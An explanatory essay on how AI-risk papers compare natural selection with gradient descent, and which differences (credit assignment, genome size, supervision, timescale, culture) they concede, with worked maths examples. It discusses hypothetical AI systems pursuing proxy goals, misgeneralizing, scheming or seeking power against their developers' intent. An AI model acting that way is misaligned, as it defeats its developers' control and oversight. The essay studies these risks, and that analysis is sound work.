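# Differences between evolution and gradient descent conceded by papers that argue for AI risk

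## The evolution argument and the two processes it compares

The evolution argument is used in AI safety, the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Natural selection favoured traits that led human ancestors to leave more descendants, yet people care about food, friendship, status and music, and many use contraception. Developers build today's AI systems with a different process, gradient descent, which also keeps whatever scores well. According to the argument, an AI system might therefore end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it to do.

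Many prominent writings on AI risk compare natural selection to gradient descent. Several of them also concede that the two processes differ, and some of the differences look large. Whether the argument still holds despite these differences depends on how the two processes work and how much the comparison is meant to prove.

### Natural selection

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more descendants become more common in a population each generation. It occurs when individuals differ, their offspring inherit some of those differences, and the inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves.

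The peppered moth is the textbook case of natural selection. It has a pale, speckled form and a dark form, determined by variants of a single gene. Dark moths became common in Britain during the industrial revolution, when soot blackened the trees they rest on, and have been disappearing since about 1970. The biologist Michael Majerus spent six years testing whether birds were causing the decline. He released 4,864 moths in a garden near Cambridge and counted a moth as eaten if it had gone from its resting place four hours after sunrise. He died before publishing the results, which Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) analysed in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*. They estimated that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was about 91% of a pale moth's, with a plausible range of 84% to 97%. This small disadvantage adds up because a moth lives for several days and every generation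 faces the same birds. Near Cambridge, the dark form fell from 12% of moths in 2001 to about 1% in 2007.

*Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value* (Walton and Stevens, 2018) describes another experiment, which gives rounder numbers for a single step. The researchers pinned paper moths with pastry bodies to lichen-covered trees and estimated that a pale moth had a 64% chance of lasting 48 hours and a dark one had a 43% chance. From 100 of each, about 64 pale and 43 dark moths would remain, so the dark share would drop from 50% to 40%. If these had been living moths, the survivors would have bred and the next generation would have carried fewer copies of the dark variant, even if no moth knew anything about camouflage.

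An animal's genes can spread through its relatives as well as its own offspring, so biologists use the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in spreading its genes, counting its effect on the reproduction of relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, the best-known result about inclusive fitness, selection can favour helping a relative when $rb > c$, where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number the relative gains, and $r$ is how closely the two are related (one half for full siblings). For example, selection can favour giving up one offspring if a full sister gains more than two.

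*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* says that organisms look *as if* they were designed to maximize inclusive fitness, and calls this a very useful approximation. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* makes it conditional on additivity, which means roughly that the effects of separate acts on reproduction simply add up. Neither statement implies that any organism aims for fitness.

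### Gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training a network means finding parameter values that make its errors small. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly shifting every parameter in the direction that locally reduces the measured error.

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, pictures a ball on a hillside in the dark. The ball's position stands for the current parameters and its height for the error. Nobody can see the lowest point, but one can let the ball roll a little, stop it, and let it roll again. In symbols, each parameter $\theta_i$ changes at every step by

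$$\Delta\theta_i = -\epsilon \, \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $J$ is the error, the fraction is the slope of the error as that one parameter changes, and $\epsilon$ is a small number, the learning rate, that sets the size of the step.

A simple example is a model that predicts taxi fares from two parameters, a fixed charge and a rate per kilometre, which start at £0 and £1. A two-kilometre ride cost £5, but the model predicts £2, a shortfall of £3. If $J$ is half the square of the shortfall, its slope is −3 for the fixed charge and −6 for the rate, because each £1 added to the rate adds £2 to the predicted fare. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the fixed charge by £0.30 and the rate by £0.60. The model now predicts £3.50, which halves the shortfall. A second step raises the prediction to £4.25.

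Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of a text. After each batch of examples, gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the billions or even trillions. Developers then usually train the model further on a score derived from human ratings of its answers. In both stages, gradient descent may settle on parameters that work better than any similar ones, even when very different parameters would work better still.

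### Training objectives and learned goals

A training objective is the score that a training process uses to change or select a system. For the taxi model, it is the error on known fares. The evolution argument is about a possible difference between the training objective and the learned goal, which is whatever the finished system pursues.

Many systems have no learned goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because someone designed it to, but does not search for ways to do so. A chess program does search, by comparing possible moves and picking the best one. When training on an objective (the "base objective") produces a network that searches for actions that score well on a learned goal, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer. It describes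 plants as following rules of thumb that natural selection fixed in advance, and humans as mesa-optimizers because they plan, which lets them do things selection never tested, such as building computers.

Why would the learned goal differ from the training objective? Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as two nested searches:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

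Training picks the parameters $\theta$ whose behaviour $\pi_\theta$ scores best on the training objective $O_{\text{base}}$. The trained system picks that behaviour because it scores best on the learned goal $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Training scores only the behaviour, so two learned goals that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. The goals "reach doors" and "reach red things" score equally well in that maze, but they would lead to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

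"Reach red things" is a proxy goal, meaning that it correlated with a high score during training but may not afterwards. If the agent then skilfully heads for the red furniture, it shows goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites an experiment in which agents earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key per box. There were more boxes than keys in training. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agents kept collecting keys, most of which no longer opened anything. Ngo and colleagues count a network as having goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes, even if nobody can identify an explicit search inside the network. This looser definition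 is enough for the evolution argument.

### The argument in premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a clear version. Imagine someone who wants agents that pass on their genes, and who runs a process like evolution to get them. The process yields agents that avoid injury, have sex and seek status, because those things used to go together with passing on genes. Give the agents birth control and the connection breaks. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

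1. Natural selection shaped humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans pursue other goals, and in new conditions these goals depart from fitness, as with contraception.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.
4. So an AI system that developers train by gradient descent may, or will, pursue something other than its training objective.

The first premise is shorthand, because selection has no plan and the biologists' claim is only about how organisms look. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly say that evolution selects for fitness "to a first approximation". The imprecision matters little as long as the premise means that differences in fitness drove the process, as bird attacks drove the change in the moths.

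On the second premise, *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that behavioural ecologists have generally assumed that people in industrial societies do not maximize fitness, because birth rates are low and many people stay childless. The causes are less settled, and *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists several competing hypotheses. The one closest to the AI argument, "adaptive lag", holds that selection never shaped human minds to optimize family size, and that modern contraception has separated sex from reproduction. A rival hypothesis attributes the decline to parents investing in skills for a wage economy. The premise requires only that low fertility departs from what selection would favour, and both hypotheses treat it that way.

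Some critics reject the premise anyway. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that humans, measured by copies of their genes, have outdone a typical great ape species by more than four orders of magnitude, and counts this as a success for evolution. The population figures are hard to dispute, but a species can become very numerous even while its members care about things other than spreading their genes and some choose to have no children. The objection is a good reply to anyone who assumes that because the goals differ, the result is a disaster by the original standard, since for humans it hasn't been so far.

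The argument then depends on premise 3, which extends it from biology to computers. The case for this premise is that both evolution and gradient descent shape a system according to its outward behaviour. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes both as blindly adjusting inner parameters until they get the required outward behaviour. Carlsmith likewise treats both as searches that select systems by their performance, with little direct control over what the systems aim for.

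The concessions mostly bear on this premise. An author can grant that gradient descent handles information differently from a genome without retracting any claim about contraception. Culture is a partial exception. If cultural change explains much of why modern humans have few children, then the human story in premise 2 is less purely about selection and its products. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a later report by Carlsmith, lists cultural accumulation among the things that complicate the comparison.

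### Three uses of the comparison

The phrase "the respects that matter" has to be vague, because how similar evolution and gradient descent must be depends on what an author uses evolution for.

Some sources use evolution only to illustrate a concept. Hanada's lecture notes use contraception and the human taste for sweet food to explain mesa-optimizers to undergraduates. That taste once helped people find scarce nutrition and now makes them overweight. Ngo and colleagues briefly mention evolved goals, such as winning social approval. For an illustration, evolution and gradient descent only need to be alike in that a score shapes a system, and the system can contain a goal that differs from the score. Even if the human example were wrong in every detail, the red doors example could replace it.

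It takes more to treat humans as an existence proof, a single real case showing that a thing can happen. Someone might believe that selecting hard enough for a result always produces a system that wants that result. Humans are a counterexample. Hubinger and colleagues claim about this much, with the qualification "to some extent". Carlsmith adds a computer simulation by Ackley and Littman, who ran artificial selection on simple agents in a world where trees gave shelter from predators. The agents became so attached to trees that, past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them. (This is weaker than it sounds, since an agent past reproductive age has little fitness left to lose.)

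Both cases are about selection, so they carry over to gradient descent only if it shares the feature that allowed the mismatch. The obvious candidate is that both processes score what a system does but leave open why it does it. For an existence proof, a difference between the processes matters if it makes the scoring determine why the system acts as it does, but not if it only makes a mismatch rarer.

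The comparison matters most when an author uses it as evidence of what to expect by default. Used this way, the human case is meant to show that training will probably produce a mismatch, or at least that anyone who expects otherwise bears the burden of proof. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, reads Yudkowsky and Soares this way. It calls the comparison their primary argument that alignment methods (methods for giving AI systems the goals their developers intend) are doomed if they are based on gradient descent. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and a sceptic, the pessimist likewise offers human evolution as empirical evidence, and the sceptic complains that she had hoped for evidence about AI.

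She has a point. One case is weak evidence of how often something happens, and it is weaker the more the causes differ. For evolution to show how often gradient descent produces mismatched goals, the two processes have to be alike in whatever determines which goals a system ends up with, so any difference that affects those causes matters. Carlsmith is more careful here than the dialogue's pessimist. He calls the frequency of such mismatches an open empirical question and supports his worry with other reasons, such as that a proxy goal may be simpler to learn than the real criterion or may give faster feedback.

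### The five differences

Five differences recur in these writings. Gradient descent calculates which way to move each parameter, while selection favours or eliminates whole organisms along with all their genes. Selection has to specify a brain through a genome, which *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* estimates at around 750 megabytes, while gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly. AI developers choose what to reward and can correct a system while it learns, whereas nobody supervised human evolution. Selection changes the genome over generations, each containing a lifetime of learning, while gradient descent changes the network after every batch of data. Finally, humans pass on much of what they learn through culture, whereas in other animals, according to Quintin Pope in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, what each generation learns is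 lost when it dies.

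## What the papers concede and where they say it

This list of five differences is compiled from several writers. Most of them hedge the comparison in general terms and name one or two specific differences at most. Some put the hedge in the main text next to the comparison, while others put it in a footnote, a comment thread or a web supplement, where readers can easily miss it.

### The 2019 footnote and the arguments it promises

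*Risks from Learned Optimization* contains the frankest disclaimer, which is also among the earliest. In footnote 8, Hubinger and colleagues write that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". They call the comparison with evolution evocative and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say that more careful arguments come later. The footnote is attached to the sentence in the introduction about evolution selecting for fitness "to a first approximation". They give no comparable warning in the surrounding paragraphs, where they conclude that we can think of evolution as a base optimizer that produced brains.

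Hubinger and colleagues express a similar concern in an earlier footnote about the term "optimization daemons", which people used when discussing this problem before 2019. They coined "mesa-optimizer" partly because the older term came out of conversations about humans and evolution and made the trained system sound too much like a person.

The paper promises better arguments in the footnote, so it makes sense to check whether those rely on evolution. The paper needs arguments both for why training would produce a mesa-optimizer at all and for why the mesa-optimizer's learned goal would differ from the training objective.

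The main argument in the first set is a small mathematical model. Suppose a system has to cope with $N$ different situations, each of which calls for its own way of behaving. Training can do a total amount of searching $P$, measured in bits, where one bit cuts the set of candidate behaviours in half. It can spend this effort on tuning behaviour for each situation in advance, or on building a network that does $x$ bits of searching for itself whenever it meets a situation. Building such a network costs $f(x)$. What remains has to stretch over all $N$ situations, so the best choice is

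$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right]$$

The network's own search, $x$, isn't divided by $N$, because the network can direct all of it at whatever situation it is in. For example, let $P$ be 100 bits and $f(x)$ be $x^2$. With two situations, the best network does 1 bit of its own search, for a total of 50.5 bits per situation, barely more than the 50 from advance tuning alone. With ten situations, its own search supplies 5 of the 12.5 bits. With twenty, all the effort goes into building the searcher, which then does 10 bits per situation, compared with 5 for a network that doesn't search. The advantage of producing something that plans therefore grows as the environment becomes more varied.

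Hubinger and colleagues bring in evolution only after the formula, to illustrate why plants follow simple rules while humans plan. The formula doesn't depend on that example. But it is, as they say, a toy model, and it doesn't show that any real training process finds such a network. They deliberately offered theory instead of demonstrations because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. That left humans as their clearest case of one optimizer producing another, so the example matters more to their argument than the word "evocative" suggests.

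The second set of arguments depends less on evolution. In one of them, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and training rewards a network whenever the lamp is lit. A network whose goal is light and one whose goal is button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The training data do contain a clue about which goal is right, because the reward arrives with the light rather than the press. But both networks earn the same reward, so training can't select between them. This is a harder form of the red doors problem, and it doesn't depend on biology.

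Another argument concerns the order in which abilities develop. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given the state of the other parts, so a part that is useful only in combination with many others tends to develop late. A network that pursues a proxy goal has to predict how its actions affect the proxy, while one that pursues the training objective itself may also have to predict how the proxy affects the objective. Hubinger and colleagues infer, in what they call an informal argument, that networks might pursue proxies at first and possibly the training objective later. They again don't mention evolution, though the argument would apply to natural selection too.

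Hubinger and colleagues do use evolution in their argument about saving effort, which is that a learned goal that is easy to act on leaves a system more capacity for planning. They imagine a child who cared only about spreading its genes, and not directly about pain. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. But the saving is large for humans because the link between stubbing a toe and reproducing is so long. A network whose actions lead quickly and visibly to a score would save much less by following a proxy for that score.

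The authors also use evolution in an argument about compression, where they concede that natural selection has to describe a brain through DNA, which gradient descent doesn't have to do. This concession appears in two places in the main text and is specific, unlike the one in footnote 8.

So the footnote is mostly accurate. The reasons for expecting a mismatched goal don't depend on the comparison with evolution, although without it they would be theoretical, with little evidence behind them.

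Explanations of the idea didn't always include the caution. *Inner Alignment*, a wiki entry on the paper's term for the problem of matching a learned goal to the training objective, introduces the problem with evolution and birth control. The entry puts "designed" in quotation marks, but then writes of evolution's goals, and of pleasure as something evolution meant as a reward for attempts at reproduction. It calls the human case a failure of inner alignment without qualifying the example. Someone who learned the concept there would think the comparison was an established instance of the problem.

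### Evidence about the size of goals

In 2020 Richard Ngo, later the first author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, published the essay series *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) His essay on goals and agency also distinguishes the training objective from the learned goal, using insects as the example instead of a bottle cap.

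Ngo mainly uses human evolution to consider how large an AI system's goals will be, which is a narrower use than the argument about contraception. Developers train systems on tasks much smaller and shorter than running a company or a country, so training won't directly select for worldwide ambitions. Selection in the ancestral environment likewise never significantly favoured people who cared about events several centuries away or on the other side of the world, yet some people now devote their lives to such things. Ngo takes this as a reason for concern that AI systems might also develop large goals that nobody trained into them.

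This is a fairly modest existence proof. It shows that goals can extend beyond the setting that produced them, which is all Ngo claims when he says that they "sometimes" will. His concluding essay separates this point from the claim that the goals will be the wrong ones. He argues for that claim on the grounds that human desires are complex and the existing tools for shaping an AI system's goals are inadequate. Showing that gradient descent is nothing like selection would therefore weaken his case for large goals, but not his stated reasons for expecting wrong ones.

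Ngo's cautions are in the main text, but they concern what human behaviour is evidence of. He points out that evolution also gave people a direct drive towards power, which makes it hard to tell how much of their ambition comes from reasoning. This makes it harder to infer from human ambition that any intelligent agent would see how useful power is. Humanity also conquered the planet without needing a plan, through many individuals inventing slightly better tools or exploring slightly further afield. Ngo is similarly wary of the intuition that understanding the world and wanting to change it go together. Selection favoured our ancestors for acting on what they knew, but a system that developers train mainly to answer questions may never acquire goals to change the world.

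Ngo goes further in the comments below the essay. A reader asked whether even a system with a modest goal would have reason to seek influence. Ngo replied that if he wanted to put a cup on a table and found that he had to achieve world peace first, he would give up, because an ordinary goal comes with a sense of what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. He was "pretty uncertain" whether AI systems would have goals like that or goals without such limits. The reader objected that humans launch rockets although nobody trained them to. Ngo answered that some people treat all their goals the way most people treat getting a coffee, without ordering ten cups to make sure that one arrives, and that an AI system might do so too. He qualifies the human precedent more here than anywhere in the essay, since he allows that even a very capable agent's goals may not grow.

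The essay on goals doesn't compare selection with gradient descent, but a companion essay comes a little closer. In it, Ngo writes that evolution "trained" humans as a species and that childhood "trained" them again as individuals, with quotation marks around the verb both times. He adds that people make progress within decades, without waiting for their genes to change, because they can think abstractly and share ideas. He offers this to explain general intelligence, not as a weakness in the comparison, but it includes timescale and culture, two of the differences that critics later stressed.

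### Looser analogies, 2021 to 2023

Carlsmith's 2021 version uses an imaginary designer, which makes the comparison with AI developers much neater than it is in the actual history. Carlsmith notes that evolution was not trying to do anything. He also leaves open how often mismatches occur, so a reader who doubts the evolutionary example can lower the estimate without rejecting his reasoning.

"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives evolution less space than earlier papers did. It mentions human evolution only in a parenthesis, while discussing how spurious correlations give rise to proxy goals. It can be brief because it also cites an experiment in which agents kept collecting keys they no longer needed. The agents were very simple, but the experiment involved gradient descent, which evidence from human evolution does not.

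Carlsmith returned to evolution more cautiously in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He calls it a "loose analogy", says that many confounders, including culture, complicate it, and questions how much to anchor on the way humans reflect on their values. That last doubt also applies to Ngo's argument. If people came to care about the distant future through a distinctively human kind of moral reflection, their example is weaker evidence of what a trained network would come to care about. A later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, also grants that AI training and natural selection differ in many notable ways.

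General disclaimers like these are honest but hard to use. A reader who sees "many confounders" learns to trust the comparison with humans less, but not whether it overstates or understates the risk from AI. Naming a specific difference can show which. For instance, if developers can correct a system while it learns, the comparison probably overstates the risk, at least as long as the corrections work. It understates the risk if gradient descent lacks something that made people kind.

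### Differences as grounds for pessimism

Yudkowsky and Soares take up that last possibility in their 2025 supplement. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* gives the most detailed account of the two processes in any of these works. Yudkowsky and Soares use the differences against an optimist who reasons that evolution produced creatures capable of love and friendship, so training might do the same. They don't present the differences as problems for their own case.

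Yudkowsky and Soares begin their reply with the training data. Human ancestors lived in groups where they had to cooperate, compete and find mates, whereas a language model learns to imitate text and solve artificial problems. They doubt that training AI systems in a simulated tribe would produce the same result as human evolution, because even evolution probably wouldn't produce it twice if it started again from something like a jellyfish, and biologists are still guessing at why friendship evolved. Most animals aren't like humans in this respect. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs to make room for their own. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that people became truly friendly, and not merely good at seeming so, partly because a small genome favours simple solutions.

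The argument is reasonable as a reply to that optimist. Kindness is a specific outcome, and the more a new process differs from the old one, the less anyone should count on getting the same outcome. But the same differences also make human evolution weaker evidence for pessimism. If gradient descent is so unlike natural selection that human kindness is no guide to AI, then human indifference to genetic fitness is less of a guide too. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that many more possible goals would count as a mismatch than as kindness, but that answer relies on the number of possible goals rather than on what happened to humans.

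The supplement also uses the comparison to explain why the language models of 2024 seemed shallow. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 126 layers, each of which performs about four operations in sequence, so it can take at most about 500 steps in a row before it has to produce the next piece of text. Gradient descent can also store vastly more patterns than selection can write into genes. Yudkowsky and Soares guess from these facts that such a model is a huge collection of fairly shallow patterns that work well together, unlike anything in biology. They call this a "wild guess" beside the claim in the main text, and add that by August 2025 the newest models already seemed less shallow.

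Their broadest warning is in a footnote on a web page that accompanies a book. They "caution against generic biological analogies" because gradient descent differs so much from natural selection. They have in mind the idea that a language model has reached the level of an insect, a lizard or a small mammal. They still allow specific and narrow analogies, made with care, and presumably count their own among them. But their reason for caution applies to any comparison between evolved creatures and trained networks, including the one between human goals and AI goals.

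### The works against the five differences

A different evolutionary argument for AI risk is easily confused with this one: natural selection will act on AI systems themselves, because companies and users will keep the systems that do best in competition and drop the others, and such selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. This is a prediction about populations of AI systems after people have built them, and it doesn't depend on gradient descent resembling evolution. Nothing its supporters say about selection is therefore a concession about training.

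The table shows how three of the works that compare the two processes treat each of the five differences. "Explicit" means the authors state it as a difference between evolution and AI training. "Implied" means they describe both sides of the contrast, or rely on it, without presenting it as a difference. "Absent" means they do neither in the passages on evolution described above.

| Work | Credit assignment | Genome as a narrow channel | Supervision | Timescale | Culture |
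|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Absent | Explicit | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Ngo, 2020 | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, 2025 | Explicit | Explicit | Implied | Implied | Absent |

Some of these marks are judgement calls. Hubinger and colleagues note that training sets individual parameters while evolution selects strings of DNA, which comes close to the point about credit assignment. But they say this to explain compression. Elsewhere they class both gradient descent and genetic algorithms, which are programs that imitate selection, as local search, a process that improves a system by small changes. They therefore stress the similarity in how evolution and gradient descent find improvements.

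Ngo's entry for supervision is "implied" because he expects researchers to aim deliberately for AI systems that pursue goals over long periods, which nobody did for human ancestors. Supervision does not necessarily make AI safer than evolution would suggest, because developers can use their control to produce the large goals that worry him. They have a reason to do so, since such goals make an AI system that manages a company more valuable.

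The supplement bases its mark for timescale on comparing a thousand generations with a thousand batches of text, which leaves out what each human learns in a lifetime. It also mentions, again in a footnote, a difference that fits none of the five columns. Selection can try out whole new ways of building an organism, while gradient descent fills in the numbers of a network whose basic design people have already fixed. The authors count this as an advantage for evolution, which they think can sometimes find deeper and more powerful tricks.

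## Credit assignment: adjusting each parameter or selecting whole organisms

Of the three works in the table, only *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* states outright that evolution and gradient descent differ in credit assignment. Credit assignment means working out which parts of a system caused a good or bad result, to change them. Gradient descent does this separately for every parameter, whereas selection acts on whole organisms. A bird that eats a dark moth removes all of that moth's genes from the population, including any that helped it resist disease.

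### Backpropagation in a four-parameter network

Backpropagation is the usual algorithm for finding the slopes in a neural network. It starts from the error and works backwards through the calculation, finding how much each number contributed.

Suppose a network has four parameters, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. It turns an input $x$ into two intermediate values, $h_1 = ax$ and $h_2 = bx$, and combines them into an output, $y = ch_1 + dh_2$. If $x = 1$, $a = 2$, $b = 1$, $c = 3$ and $d = -1$, then $h_1$ is 2, $h_2$ is 1 and the output is 5. The correct answer is 4, so the output is 1 too high.

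If the error is half the square of that difference, its slope with respect to the output is 1. The parameter $c$ multiplies $h_1$, which is 2, so its slope is 2, and $d$ multiplies $h_2$, which is 1, so its slope is 1. The parameter $a$ affects the output only through $h_1$, which the network then multiplies by 3, so its slope is 3. In the same way, $b$ has a slope of −1. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step of gradient descent makes these changes:

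| Parameter | Value before | Slope of the error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 3 | 1.85 |
| $b$ | 1 | −1 | 1.05 |
| $c$ | 3 | 2 | 2.90 |
| $d$ | −1 | 1 | −1.05 |

The output falls from 5 to about 4.26. Three of the parameters go down, but $b$ goes up, because raising $b$ lowers the output. Backpropagation works the same way in a network with billions of parameters, and finding all the slopes takes only about twice as much computation as producing the output.

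### Selection on the same four numbers

Now suppose the four numbers are genes, and that organisms whose output is closer to 4 leave more offspring. A parent with the original values has a mutant offspring in which $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0.1 lower and $d$ is 0.1 higher. Its output is 4.70, which is closer to 4 than its parent's 5, so it will tend to leave more descendants. But the changes to $b$ and $d$ moved its output away from 4, and without them it would have been 4.51. The mutant passes on all four changes together, because its success depends on their combined effect.

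Sexual reproduction helps to separate them by shuffling genes, so that each variant turns up in many different combinations. In a population of sixteen organisms, one for every way of raising or lowering each of the four genes by 0.1, the eight with the lower $a$ have an average output of 4.7 and the eight with the higher $a$ average 5.3. Dividing the difference by 0.2, the gap between the variants, gives 3, which is the slope for $a$ in the table. The same calculation gives −1 for $b$, 2 for $c$ and 1 for $d$, which also equal the slopes in the table.

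A population that mixes its genes contains information about the effect of each gene separately. Selection acts on this information, since variants that do well on average across many bodies become more common. But getting it requires many organisms, and accidents unrelated to their genes make it less reliable.

Biologists have an equation for the result. In 1979 Russell Lande showed that, for traits that many genes each affect slightly, the change in a population's average traits over one generation is

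$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\beta$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the list of average trait values, and $\beta$ is the selection gradient, which measures how steeply reproductive success rises with each trait when the others stay the same. $G$ is a table of genetic variances and covariances, which measure how much heritable variation each trait has and how far the traits tend to be inherited together.

Suppose that selection on a population of birds favours longer legs, with a gradient of 0.5, and slightly shorter beaks, with a gradient of −0.2. Suppose also that the same genes tend to lengthen both. With a genetic variance of 0.5 for each trait and a covariance of 0.4, the change is

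$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ -0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.17\\ 0.10\end{pmatrix}$$

Legs get longer, but so do beaks, even though selection favours shorter beaks. Plain gradient descent on the same two slopes would have lengthened the legs and shortened the beaks. Selection also can't change a trait that has no heritable variation, however useful the change would be. Still, Lande's equation includes a gradient. Selection moves a population toward higher fitness, though the available variation changes the direction it takes.

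### Evolution strategies

Computer scientists use the averaging trick deliberately. In a family of methods called evolution strategies, a program makes many copies of a network, adds random noise to the parameters of each copy, scores them all, and moves the original network towards the copies that did well. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the estimate of the gradient as

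$$\nabla_\mu \bar{f} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[v\,f(\mu+\sigma v)\big] \approx \frac{1}{\sigma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, f(\mu + \sigma v_i)$$

where $\mu$ is the current list of parameters, $v_i$ is the random noise in copy number $i$, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $N$ is the number of copies, $f$ is the score and $\bar{f}$ is the average score of noisy copies. The program never calculates the slope of $f$. It needs only one score per copy, much as selection gets only a number of offspring.

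The estimate becomes noisier as the number of parameters grows, because a few scores have to provide information about all of them. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, derive how much of a step goes in the right direction when the score changes in proportion to the parameters. The share of the squared movement that lies along the true gradient is

$$\chi = \frac{1+(N+1)s}{d+(N+1)s}$$

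where $d$ is the number of parameters and $s$, which is at most 1, is the share of the variation in scores that the gradient explains. In the best case, thirty copies of a four-parameter network give a share of 91%. Thirty copies of a network with four billion parameters give about 0.0000008%, and the rest of the movement is random.

That random movement adds up to a random walk. If only chance moves the parameters, the expected squared distance from the start after $T$ steps is $\alpha^2Td/N$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With the settings that Hoy and colleagues used for a four-billion-parameter language model, this formula predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps, and they measured 87.28. Yet the model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from about 20% to 75% in those steps. This is possible because most changes to a large network's parameters barely affect any one task,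 so the model can drift a long way while a tiny part of each step improves the score.

New results show that evolution strategies can work for large models, although researchers used to think the noise made them useless at that scale. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the update approaches the true gradient if the size of the noise shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the network grows. They also used over a million copies to train a language model from scratch. It needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 3.58 for a network they trained by backpropagation. Fewer bits are better, but the two networks had different designs, so the difference may not come from the training method. Their method saves computation by using noise with a simple structure. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that the simplest version adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance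 at a typical network width of 4,096.

Evolution strategies are still more orderly than biological evolution. A program records the exact noise added to each copy and uses every score in one calculation, while nothing in nature keeps such records.

### When mutation and selection approximate gradient descent

Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI safety, has argued that selection itself is equivalent to a noisy form of gradient descent under certain conditions. In his simplest model, a parent has two offspring and only one of them becomes the next parent. Let one be an exact copy with genome $x$ and the other a mutant with genome $x+\delta$. If they are equally fit, each has an even chance. If the mutant is slightly fitter, its chance is slightly higher, roughly $\tfrac12 + k\,\delta\cdot\nabla f$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of fitness and $k$ measures how strict selection is. The average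 change per generation is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,(\tfrac12 + k\,\delta\cdot\nabla f)\big] = k\sigma^2\,\nabla f$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the mutations in each direction. The halves cancel because a mutation in one direction is as likely as its opposite. What remains points straight up the fitness gradient.

The result depends on six conditions:

1. Each genome has a fixed fitness, whatever the rest of the population is like.
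2. The genome is a list of continuous numbers, and its length never changes.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are vanishingly small.
5. The population is a single parent or its two offspring.
6. Lineages never exchange genes.

Sourbut grants that none of these conditions holds fully in nature. He also sketches a version with a large population whose members exchange genes. This version drops the last two conditions but assumes that genes eventually mix through the entire population, which rules out the formation of new species.

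Under the fourth condition, selection follows the gradient more closely but also more slowly. The average progress per generation is proportional to $\sigma^2$, while the random drift is proportional to $\sigma$. Halving the size of mutations therefore quarters the progress but only halves the drift, so the population needs four times as many generations before progress stands out from the drift.

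One critic raised several objections on the forum where Sourbut published the proof. Step size in Sourbut's model depends on the gradient differently than in ordinary gradient descent, and real training works well even with fairly large steps, where the proof no longer applies. The noise also differs. Developers calculate each gradient from a small batch of data, so two parameters may always rise or fall together because the same examples affect both, whereas the mutations in Sourbut's model change each parameter independently. And a real population spread over a complicated fitness landscape would soon split into separate lineages heading in different directions, while gradient descent on a single network follows one path.

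The critic also doubted that the result means much. Within a tiny neighbourhood, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any method that selects for better scores will follow it on average.

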